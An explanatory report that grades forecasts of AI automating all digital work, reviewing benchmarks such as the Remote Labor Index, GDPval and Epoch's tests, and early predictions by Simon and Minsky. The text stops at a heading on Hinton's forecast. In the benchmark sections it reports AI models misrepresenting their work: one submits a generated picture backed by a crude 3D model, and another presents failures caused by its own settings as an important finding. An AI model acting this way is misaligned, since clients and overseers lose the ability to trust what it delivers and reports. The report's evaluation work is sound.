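# Short-deadline predictions that AI will do all digital work, and how accurate they have been

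## What "all digital tasks" means and how a dated prediction is scored

Since about 1960, prominent people in computing have predicted that machines would soon do everything a person can do in an office or at a computer. Several recent predictions, made as artificial intelligence (AI) became able to write, program and operate software, set deadlines six months to three years away. How much should we believe such deadlines, and how should we judge them?

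None of the predictions that AI would do all computer work in place of people by December 2026 or earlier came true. The record is better for the weaker claim that AI will manage most such tasks in a test. In November 2026 the best model scored 88.3% on GDPval, a set of office tasks from 44 occupations, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. On a harder test made of real freelance projects, the best AI completed 15.8% of them to a standard a paying client would accept, up from 2.5% at the test's release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Many of the people who distrusted the deadlines were also wrong, because they expected too little of AI.

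### Tasks, jobs and the word "all"

A digital task is work whose inputs and outputs all pass through a computer, so that a remote worker could do it. Matching a bank statement to a ledger is a digital task, and so is haggling with a supplier over a video call. Full automation means that AI does the whole task to a professional standard and nobody has to fix the result.

Many predictions refer instead to "knowledge work", a vague term. In *Defining the term knowledge worker*, De Sordi, Azevedo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 223 articles that used the phrase and found that 67.7% did not define it. Some applied it to jobs that were mostly operational. Surgeons are knowledge workers by most accounts, but their central task, operating on patients, is physical. A prediction about knowledge work therefore has to be restated in terms of digital tasks before anyone can check it.

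An occupation can be classed as digital when most, but not all, of its tasks are. To choose occupations for OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) took each occupation's list of tasks from a US government database, used an AI model to label every task as digital or not, and weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. An occupation counted as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. That's a sensible way to pick occupations for a test, but AI could do every digital task in one of these occupations and still leave up to 40% of the work undone.

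"Most" is also much easier to check than "all", because a decent sample of tasks is enough. A single exception makes "all" false, and no existing test covers every kind of work where there might be one. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a newsletter summary of research on the subject, gives the combined coverage of the tests studied as 56.5% of work activities. (An agent is an AI model that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet; a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.) It would be pedantic to fail a predictor over one freak task, so a fair reading of "all" allows for oddities, but not for whole kinds of work that still need a person.

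### An accountant's month

A prediction can be right about the tasks in accounting without being right about the job. At the end of each month, an accountant closes the books by checking that two records of the same money agree, posting invoices and journal entries, comparing results with the budget and explaining the differences, and working out costs the company has incurred but not yet paid. The accountant does all of this on a computer.

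*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of this work, with 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. Experienced accountants wrote a checklist for each task, averaging about 14 items. In July 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the items. By November the top score was 71.5%, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, but the test then had 100 tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The tasks are harder than an ordinary month's work, because the builders chose companies whose tasks three leading models had done badly on.

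In one sample task, a law firm wants someone to check its record of costs advanced on behalf of clients. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 found that the firm's two records agreed, both at zero, and reported that the accounts needed no adjustment. But both were zero because the firm had booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense instead of an asset. The model missed this error, which the experts had built the task around, and met 11 of the 24 grading items.

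If next year's model made no such mistakes, "AI will do the month-end close" would be true, and the accountant would still have a job. Benchek and colleagues left out tax, audit, external reporting and the accounts of groups of companies. They also left out any task that needs a human partway through, so their test doesn't cover the skill of knowing when to ask a question instead of guessing. According to *Accountants and Auditors*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to the occupation, the job also involves face-to-face meetings with managers and clients, and any accountant who files a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, must hold a licence.

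Preparing a tax return is a digital task, so AI has to do it before "all digital tasks" is true, but a meeting in a client's office isn't one. Filing the return is harder to classify because it happens entirely on a computer, but the law reserves it for a licensed person, and a better model wouldn't change that. On how much of the job is remote, a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey lists telework for 73.8% of accountants and auditors.

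Other tests have similar gaps. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on communication between people, extensive tacit knowledge or a company's own software. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the freelance test, excluded projects that required human interaction. These exclusions are reasonable, since conversations are hard to standardise and grade, but they mean that perfect scores on all these tests would not establish that AI can do everything a remote worker does. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expected AI with high scores to change jobs instead of ending them, with people spending more of the day planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do.

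The limited field evidence on accountants fits that, though it comes from weaker models than those of late 2026. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie that combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used AI finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner and spent 8.5% less time on routine processing. AI left audit, tax strategy and valuation largely untouched.

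### Capability, reliability and use

So "AI can do accounting" might mean at least three things, and a prediction can come true on one while failing on the others.

Every prediction, from the 1960s to 2026, gets separate verdicts on capability, reliability and use. Capability means AI can do the task in a test. Reliability means it does the task dependably, without human correction. Use means employers have AI do the task.

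The gap between the first two is large. In *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) ran every model on every task eight times because accounts have to be right every month, not just once. The best model on capability got 21.5% of the tasks fully right at least once in eight tries, while the best on reliability got 2.6% right all eight times. For 58% of the tasks, no model ever produced a fully correct solution.

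If a model has a 90% chance of getting a task right on each try, and the tries are independent, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries. But its chance of succeeding all eight times is 0.9^8, or about 43%. To have a 90% chance of succeeding all eight times, it would need to be right 98.7% of the time. This is why a model can seem able to do a task in a demonstration and still need someone to check everything it produces.

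Use usually comes last, for reasons including law, habit, cost and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports, based on the institute's own polling, that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

Mixing up the readings can change a verdict. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public tally of predictions by the AI Forecast Ledger, marked this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States had grown. That number is a test of use, but Hinton's prediction about performance was a claim about capability, which a headcount can't confirm or refute. The ledger's test still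 has some justification, because the advice to stop training radiologists makes little sense unless demand for them is about to fall.

### Turning loose speech into a date

People rarely give an exact deadline for their predictions. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said in February 2026 that AI would automate most office tasks "within 12 to 18 months", so the deadline could be either February or August 2027.

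This report gives each prediction the latest deadline its wording reasonably allows, so that nobody can blame a failure on a strict reading. It counts time from the day the person spoke or published. If the person gave a range, the report uses the far end, so "a year or two" means two years, and Suleyman's deadline is August 2027. "By 2027" and "in 2027" both mean by the last day of that year.

Hedged statements also need a rule. "AI could do this by next year" is consistent with any outcome, so it counts as a prediction only if the speaker said elsewhere that the event was likely. "I'd be surprised if not" commits the speaker to thinking the event more likely than not, so it gets a deadline and a verdict. It doesn't give a specific probability, because one person might be surprised by anything with less than a 30% chance and another only by something with less than a 5% chance.

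### Probabilities, Brier scores and delays

Without a stated probability, a prediction can't be used to measure calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the things they call 90% likely will happen, and about one in ten won't. So a single miss can't show that someone is badly calibrated, even when they gave a probability.

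Forecasts that include a probability are usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the event does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.64. Answering 50% to every question earns 0.25 each time, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by always answering 50%.

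Exaggerating confidence also worsens a forecaster's expected score. If someone correctly thinks an event is 60% likely, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 90% to sound bold gives 0.33.

Predictions that give only a date need a cruder measure, the delay factor, which is the time an event took divided by the time predicted. If someone said "within one year" in December 2023 and the event happened in December 2025, the factor is 2. If it still hadn't happened by December 2026, the factor is at least 3, and that minimum rises by one with each further year of waiting. Before the deadline, the minimum is below 1 and doesn't show whether the event will be late.

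The delay factor also penalizes short deadlines heavily. A one-year forecast that comes true two years late has a factor of 3, the same as a twenty-year forecast that comes true forty years late. The delay in years should therefore appear beside the factor.

### Famous predictions and unreleased models

By September 2026 the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its eleven predictions, and one had come true. If all five forecasters had stated 90%, their average Brier score would have been a very poor 0.65. These five are too selective a sample to show how often AI predictions come true in general. The ledger is meant to log the "loudest" ones, and predictions usually get that attention because they are extreme or come from someone with a company to promote. Thousands of duller forecasts, some of them quite accurate, never made the news. The five also all had target dates of 2025 or earlier,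 so the tally leaves out everyone who allowed more time. Any list of well-known cases, including Simon, Musk and Suleyman, is selective in the same way, so it can show how those particular claims fared and why, but not how accurate AI forecasting is in general.

The other caution, which favours the predictors, is that scores for public models understate what AI can do on a given date, because AI companies hold stronger models than the ones they have released. The software around a model can also keep its scores below its ability. Brand and Burnham noted that the first runs of the freelance test gave the models one hour per project and few relevant programs. A claim about capability that seems to miss by a few months may therefore have come true on time inside a laboratory. This doesn't change the verdict on a claim that misses by many years, and it hardly affects the verdict on use, because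 employers can't use a model they have no access to.

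## What tests of computer work showed by December 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 79.5% on one test of computer work and 20.8% on another, so someone could quote an accurate score to support either optimism or scepticism. How to interpret a score depends on what the tasks were, who graded them and what 100% would mean, and the main tests differ on all three.

The low score comes from the Remote Labor Index, the test made of freelance projects. Of the tests, it comes closest to checking whether someone who paid for a piece of work would accept the AI's version, which is what the predictions are about.

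### Real jobs for real clients

To build the index, Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work from 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, paying an average of $41 per sample. They added a few dozen projects from elsewhere and removed any that were incomplete or unsuitable, which left 240 projects in 23 fields, including product design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals over 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000 in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

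The AI gets the client's brief and files and produces its own version of the finished work. Human graders compare that version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit for work that comes close. Mazeika and colleagues considered detailed checklists but had graders judge the work as a whole, because in early trials a design could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

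A score of 100% would mean that AI had matched or beaten a paid professional on all of these commissions. A typical professional would probably score below 100% too, because another freelancer given the same brief wouldn't always match the original work.

But the test is also narrower than its name suggests. Its 23 fields come from the 64 categories of work on Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues left out search engine optimisation, because the results take too long to appear, and back-end programming (the part of a website or app that users never see), because graders couldn't easily inspect it in their viewer. Brand and Burnham pointed out that graders have to be able to see or hear the result, which tilts the test towards multimedia. AI models are generally better with text and code than with pictures and 3D shapes, so they might well score higher on a broader sample of remote work.

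Three people judge each project, and the majority decides. Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, reports 94.4% agreement among graders on its results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. This is little evidence that the grading was consistent in the early results, when AI failed almost everything, because two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects without looking at the work would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951). The best score is now much nearer the middle of the range, so there are probably more borderline cases, and the graders' consistency matters more.

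### A bathroom that didn't exist

In one of the architecture projects, a client supplies a scanned plan from the property register, photographs of the site and measurements. The client wants a clean floor plan with dimensions, options for arranging the furniture, and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The natural approach is to draw the rooms to scale, build a 3D model from the drawing and make the pictures from the model, so that the bathroom in the pictures would fit in the actual room.

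OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom. According to the Center for AI Safety, it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model submitted with it was a set of crude, misshapen blocks with no surface detail. Fable 5 produced a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed model, but its work still wasn't good enough for a client to accept. For another project, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring that looked fine at first, but closer inspection showed problems with the prongs that hold the stone.

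The bathroom picture also helps explain why people still do the grading. To catch the fake, a grader has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the geometry. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge meant to do this, and tuned it so that its average score for four older models matched the human graders' 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from the human graders, and gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them, but its scores for the newest models were two to three times too high.

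Scale AI also sorted the failures by cause in an analysis from the test's early days. Of the failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality, often at the level of a child's or an amateur's work, and 35.7% were incomplete, with files missing or videos that stopped early. Corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files affected 17.6%, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape from one view to the next. The figures add up to more than 100% because some projects failed in several ways. AI succeeded mostly at separating voices from music, writing reports, looking up data, and making sound effects, logos and advertisements.

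Some of these faults are easier to fix than others. Giving an agent more time and a way to check its files before it submits them should stop it from submitting incomplete videos, but making its work look better requires a better model.

### From 6 projects to 99

| Date | Best AI | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
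| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5's record of 15.8% lasted only a few months. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model it released in November 2026, lists a score of 41.3%, so by December the best public AI could do about two-fifths of these projects, up from about a sixth in July. That was about twice the score of the next best model on the page, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which is listed at 21.3%. The page also lists GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2's immediate predecessor, at 17.9%.

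Many news reports gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that US export controls interrupted the test when Fable 5 had attempted only 218 of the 240 projects. If it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6% and still led the table. The later figure of 15.8% falls between these two scores.

Part of the rise since 2025 came from better testing conditions. An AI model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and the early scaffolds were poor. Brand and Burnham's complaint about the one-hour limit and missing programs applied to the first round. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, an agent had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics chip when it needed one. A second agent acted as a demanding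 client, comparing the files with the brief and sending them back for revision until it accepted them or the money ran out.

It's hard to say how much these changes contributed. Brand and Burnham reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with the longer time limit and extra software, so these did little for a model that couldn't make good use of them. The published scores don't separate the effect of the critic from that of better models. Either way, the 2.5% in October 2025 was probably a bit too low, which makes the rise since then look steeper than it was.

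The tests were also expensive to run. The spending limit in July was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose prices were higher. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), compared with an average of $633 for the human professionals. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished within the limit, but that cost doesn't include the wages of whoever has to separate the acceptable results from the rest.

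### One employer's ordinary work

Most office work doesn't come with the clear brief that freelance projects have. Epoch AI tried to test AI on work more like this by using its own staff's jobs. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the original version of the test, in which one researcher, Anson Ho, picked tasks he did regularly and tried to get the best agents to do them. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

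The institute then expanded the trial into the Epoch Automation Reports, which cover five categories of its work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The AI has to gather the context and use the tools as an employee would. Graders use a checklist with the same standards they would apply to a colleague, so a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the checklist items on average.

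None of the work was usable as it stood. Epoch would have rejected each piece or sent it back for revision if a human had submitted it.

Some of the mistakes were ones that only an expert would catch. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up might well have believed it. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too crowded to communicate much, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement.

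The 65% average excludes a basic chart-making task that Hong and colleagues removed from the test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task makes sense if the aim is to find what AI still can't do, but the average then understates how much of the original list AI can handle. The score could also stay below 100% for years while Epoch hands one task after another to AI.

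Newer models also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two that top Epoch's index of general AI capability. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

This test covers one small employer with its own preferences about charts, and the people who wrote the tasks also set the standard, so 65% is not a reliable estimate for office work in general. But it is the only one of these tests graded by the people who would bear the consequences of using the work, so their refusal to use it unedited is hard to dismiss.

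### Beating a professional on paper

AI systems score much higher on GDPval. Experts from 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. In one task that Brand and Burnham describe, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a possible customer. The AI gets the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and returns a spreadsheet.

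Expert graders compare the AI's work with a professional's and either pick the better one or call it a tie. The headline score is usually the AI's share of wins plus ties. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro led with 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

A score of 74% means that AI was past human level, at least by this measure, though readers can easily take it to mean three-quarters of the way there. Graders preferred the professional in the other 26% of comparisons, and they preferred the AI more than twice as often as that. If the AI and the professionals had been equally good, with the same number of ties, each side would have won 43% of comparisons, and the AI's score, which counts ties, would have been 57%. The November record of 88.3% is further above 57%, and a score of 100% would mean that graders never preferred the professional.

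AI hasn't taken over these 44 occupations partly because its work can beat a professional's attempt and still contain errors. If the human's report has two errors and the AI's has one, the AI may win the comparison, but someone still has to find the error. Brand and Burnham also noted that little is known about what the test does to make experts judge the work as a paying customer would, instead of reacting to its appearance. And about 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write after that period has ended.

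Most of the answer is that GDPval gives the AI exactly the material it needs. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from Mercor, the company behind the accounting test, removes some of that help. It has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and the AI has to find the relevant material in a deliberately messy set of files. In one task, it must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The folders include privacy laws from outside the European Union and papers about an unrelated client.

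These tasks take experts about two hours, much less than GDPval's. Yet in February 2026 the best model, Opus 4.6, scored just 30% on them, while the top score on GDPval was 74%. The mess is probably one cause, and another is that the builders revised the tasks to make them harder for AI models. Brand and Burnham suspected that the scaffold also held the models back, since it gave them 79 tools to learn, many of which an ordinary programming library could have replaced. Because the tasks were made difficult on purpose, AI may be able to do more than 30% of a junior banker's work. But even a score of 100% wouldn't mean it could do all of that work, because an AI grader checks each answer against a fixed list of facts, and roughly nine in ten of the answers are plain text.

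GDPval's choice of occupations is also controversial. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argued that GDPval was wrong to choose its fields by their share of the economy, because many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of a top model. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November, despite doing poorly in software engineering. Their argument is reasonable for tracking the best models, but not for checking a claim about all digital tasks, because that claim also covers the dull work in government offices and estate agencies that GDPx leaves out.

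### Using the mouse and keyboard

Some tests measure whether AI can operate a computer at all, rather than whether its work meets a professional standard. The best known is OSWorld, in which the model uses a desktop computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. This ability matters for the predictions because much office software has no convenient interface for other programs, so an AI has to use the screen to do work that depends on that software.

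According to OpenAI's page on the model, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The gain in speed arguably matters more to employers, since an assistant that needs over an hour for an ordinary computer task is hard to work with.

The 79.5% at the start of this section is GPT-6 Astra's score on part of a later version, OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic lists 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on the same set. These scores include partial credit for tasks that a model only partly completes. A perfect score would show that AI can use the programs in the test, but not that the work it produced with them, such as a floor plan, was any good.

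### Measuring AI by the length of the task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports its results in hours and minutes instead of percentages. These results have strongly influenced predictions about AI.

The method starts with a set of tasks that skilled people have been timed doing. Some take a minute and others take many hours. The AI attempts every task, usually several times. METR then fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to a task's length, measured by how long it takes people. The curve normally slopes down, because AI tends to fail more often at longer tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, most often 50%.

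In a simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is 1/2, whatever b is. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours and b is 1. It then has an 80% chance on two-hour tasks, because 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. For a 98% chance, the task has to be under ten minutes long. So "AI can do a full day's work" and "AI can be trusted with ten minutes' work" could both describe the same model, and a reader who hears only the longer figure will badly misjudge how dependable it is.

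These horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, according to a November 2026 estimate. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

But the tasks behind the original measurements were mostly in software, where a program can check the result. The Center for AI Safety tried the method on other computer work, using the Remote Labor Index, which records how long each project took the professional, and found that it did not carry over. The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer, and without a decline there was no sensible point at which to read off a horizon.

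The time a freelance project would take a person was a poor guide to whether AI could do it, because the projects needed such different skills. A skilled musician can write down a piece of music by ear fairly quickly, and a person can easily try out a fast-moving video game and report what's wrong with it, but the models could do neither. The same models could finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours. Time is a decent guide to difficulty when all the tasks draw on similar skills. Across all computer work, it matters more whether a task needs something the AI is bad at, such as hearing, timing or taste. A time horizon of a week, measured on software, therefore doesn't show that AI can do any week-long office project.

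### Why the same model gets such different scores

Differences between models explain very little of the disagreement, as the results for two models show. The table includes AA-Briefcase, another test of office work that appears in Anthropic's comparison.

| Test | What earns credit | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Whole project at least as good as the professional's | 20.8% | 41.3% |
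| AA-Briefcase | Items on a checklist | 52.0% | 66.1% |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Items on a checklist | 65% | Below employee standard |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks on a desktop computer | 72.6% | Not listed |
| OSWorld 2.1 (part) | Tasks on a desktop computer, with partial credit | 79.5% | 89.3% |

Partial credit explains much of this. If a task has 20 requirements and an AI has a 95% chance of meeting each one independently, it will average 95% on a checklist. But a client who insists on all 20 would accept the work only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). The gap is usually smaller in practice, because real requirements aren't independent and clients overlook small faults, but it is always in the same direction. This explains how models could meet 65% of Epoch's items without producing one piece of work that Epoch would accept.

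Results also depend on whether graders use a checklist or compare two pieces of work. Anthropic lists both kinds of result for AA-Briefcase. On the checklist, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5 scored about the same, at 61.8% and 61.2%. In head-to-head comparisons, Opus 5.5 had an Elo rating of 1,800 and Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,611. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Opus 5.5 would win about three comparisons in four. Two models can include the same number of required facts even if one presents them in a way that readers much prefer.

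GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the AI complete instructions and the files it needs. In most jobs, somebody first has to work out what the boss wants and which of several spreadsheets is current, and neither test measures that work. This distorts the Remote Labor Index less, since freelancers often get a self-contained brief from a stranger.

The type of output also matters. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, and mostly produce office documents. Remote Labor Index tasks require animations and 3D models, with many small details to get right. The test that most resembles a particular job is a better guide to whether AI can do it than an average of the scores.

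GDPval is probably the fairest of these tests for judging a prediction about "most" digital tasks, because it covers so many occupations, and AI does very well on it. But the weakest results matter most for a prediction about "all" digital tasks, because an AI that scores 88% on office documents and 41% on freelance projects can't do everything a person can do at a computer.

### What perfect scores would leave open

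Brand and Burnham doubt that high scores on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents would mean the end of whole professions, because of how these tests are designed.

All three tests give the AI one set of instructions and grade one set of results. A real client may change their mind, or realise from a draft that they asked for the wrong thing. The tests also leave out the business context of each task. An employee preparing a quote may need to know that the customer always pays late, or that the company is trying to stop selling that line of products, which the files won't mention. The builders also removed private and confidential details from the data, which may have made it simpler than real data.

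Brand and Burnham compare these tests to SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. It consists of small, well-described repairs to existing software and covers only a narrow part of a programmer's job.

Every test leaves something out, so a sceptic can always say that the test missed the real job, and could still say so if AI were doing all of it. The rise from 6 freelance projects to 99 in about a year is strong evidence that AI is getting better at actual work, because the projects were real commissions. By November 2026, the 2.5% result from late 2025 was a weak argument for dismissing the whole idea of automation.

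The scores also don't measure whether the AI can tell its good work from its bad. Fable 5.2 matched the professional on about 99 of the 240 projects. If it could reliably pick out those 99, a client could accept them unchecked and send the other 141 to a freelancer, which would fully automate about two-fifths of the list. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own output, which is why it added a critic, and its AI judge passed far too much of the newest models' work. Until AI gets better at judging such work, a person has to check all 240 projects.

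## Simon, Minsky and Hinton: early deadlines for office work, general intelligence and radiology

Since nobody in 1960 had benchmarks like these, we can only judge the early predictions by what machines were doing in offices, laboratories and hospitals when the deadlines arrived.

### Simon: any work a man can do

Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known early prediction about work. In *The New Science of Management Decision*, Simon (1960) wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In an essay from the same year, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", he wrote that machines would have the technical ability to replace people in every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years. This was an early forecast about digital tasks because it covered all office work,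 though it also covered manual work.

Counting from 1960, the twenty years ended in 1980. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online list of failed forecasts, instead dates the sentence to 1965, when Simon published a book on automation, and sets the deadline at 1985. The prediction had not come true by either date.

Simon was optimistic because computers had just begun to do things that people had thought required a mind. In a 1957 talk written with his colleague Allen Newell, he said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that the range of problems they could handle would grow until it matched the range people handle. As Conversable Economist (2020) noted, the two expected extreme changes within about ten years, including a computer becoming world chess champion. That took about four times as long as they expected, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov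 in 1997.

The chess forecast mattered because many early researchers thought that a program able to play great chess would capture the core of human thought. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives this belief as one likely cause of the early optimism. Deep Blue showed that the belief was wrong, since it could beat the champion but could not do office work.

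People who quote the twenty-year sentence usually leave out the distinction Simon drew next, between what machines would be able to do and what it would be economical to have them do. He thought people would keep many jobs even if machines could do all of them, because of comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it.

Suppose a machine can process 1,000 invoices or settle four disputes with suppliers in an hour, and a clerk can process ten invoices or settle two disputes. The machine is better at both. But for each dispute it settles, the machine leaves 250 invoices unprocessed, while the clerk leaves only five, so the firm should give the disputes to the clerk. This argument depends on machine time being scarce, as it was in 1960. If a second machine costs less than the clerk's wages, the firm can buy one to settle the disputes.

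Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem-solving that nobody had reduced to a procedure, and in services where customers want to deal with a person face to face. He also thought people would spend less time on an organisation's daily work and more on maintaining the system that did it. Langlois (2002) judged in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that the predictions in Simon's essay on the corporation "hold up remarkably well".

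By the late 1970s most large organisations had computerised billing and payroll, and many used computers to control stock. In the 1980s companies added expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One of these, R1, configured customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1988 the chemical company DuPont was using 100 such systems and developing another 500, according to a textbook account that Muehlhauser quotes.

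Each of these systems did one narrow job, and by then Simon was fairly restrained about them. In Creative Computing (1983), he described Caduceus, a program for internal medicine, as good enough at diagnosis to be worth consulting on a difficult case. That made it useful, but it couldn't do everything a doctor can do.

Simon was clearly wrong about capability, whether the deadline was 1980 or 1985. His claim was still false in December 2026, when the best public AI could match the professional on about two-fifths of the Remote Labor Index's projects, so the delay factor is already more than 3. On reliability, computers did run payrolls dependably, but payroll is a tiny share of "any work". On use, he never said that employers would replace everyone, and his picture of people working around the machines was fairly accurate. But he was partly right for the wrong reason, since people kept most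 of their office jobs in 1985 mainly because computers couldn't do them.

### Minsky: a quotation he denied

*Life* magazine printed a much bolder forecast in November 1970, when *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Other researchers reportedly thought this was a bit hopeful and asked for 15 years.

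Minsky denied saying it. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. He also said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, although the article opens with a detailed account of the robot pushing a block off a platform.

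There are other reasons to distrust the article. It misspells the name of the robot Shakey and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It also suggests that Shakey could explore the moon for months at a time with the right equipment. According to a history that Muehlhauser cites, the robot could barely navigate a straight corridor.

The quotation is too doubtful to count as Minsky's forecast, though he may have said something like it and had a motive to deny it once it looked foolish. It's better evidence of what *Life* told its readers to expect. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions nevertheless lists it as a failed prediction of Minsky's, with a deadline of 1978.

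Minsky's own writing is a safer source. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, the deadline was 1997, and he was wrong by a wide margin. Even so, he allowed about four times as long as in the *Life* quotation.

In later years Minsky favoured his colleague John McCarthy's forecast that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to 400 years, a range so wide that it would be hard to prove wrong. Muehlhauser couldn't find Minsky endorsing this forecast before 1981, so it doesn't show what Minsky believed in 1970.

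### Hinton: five years, or perhaps ten

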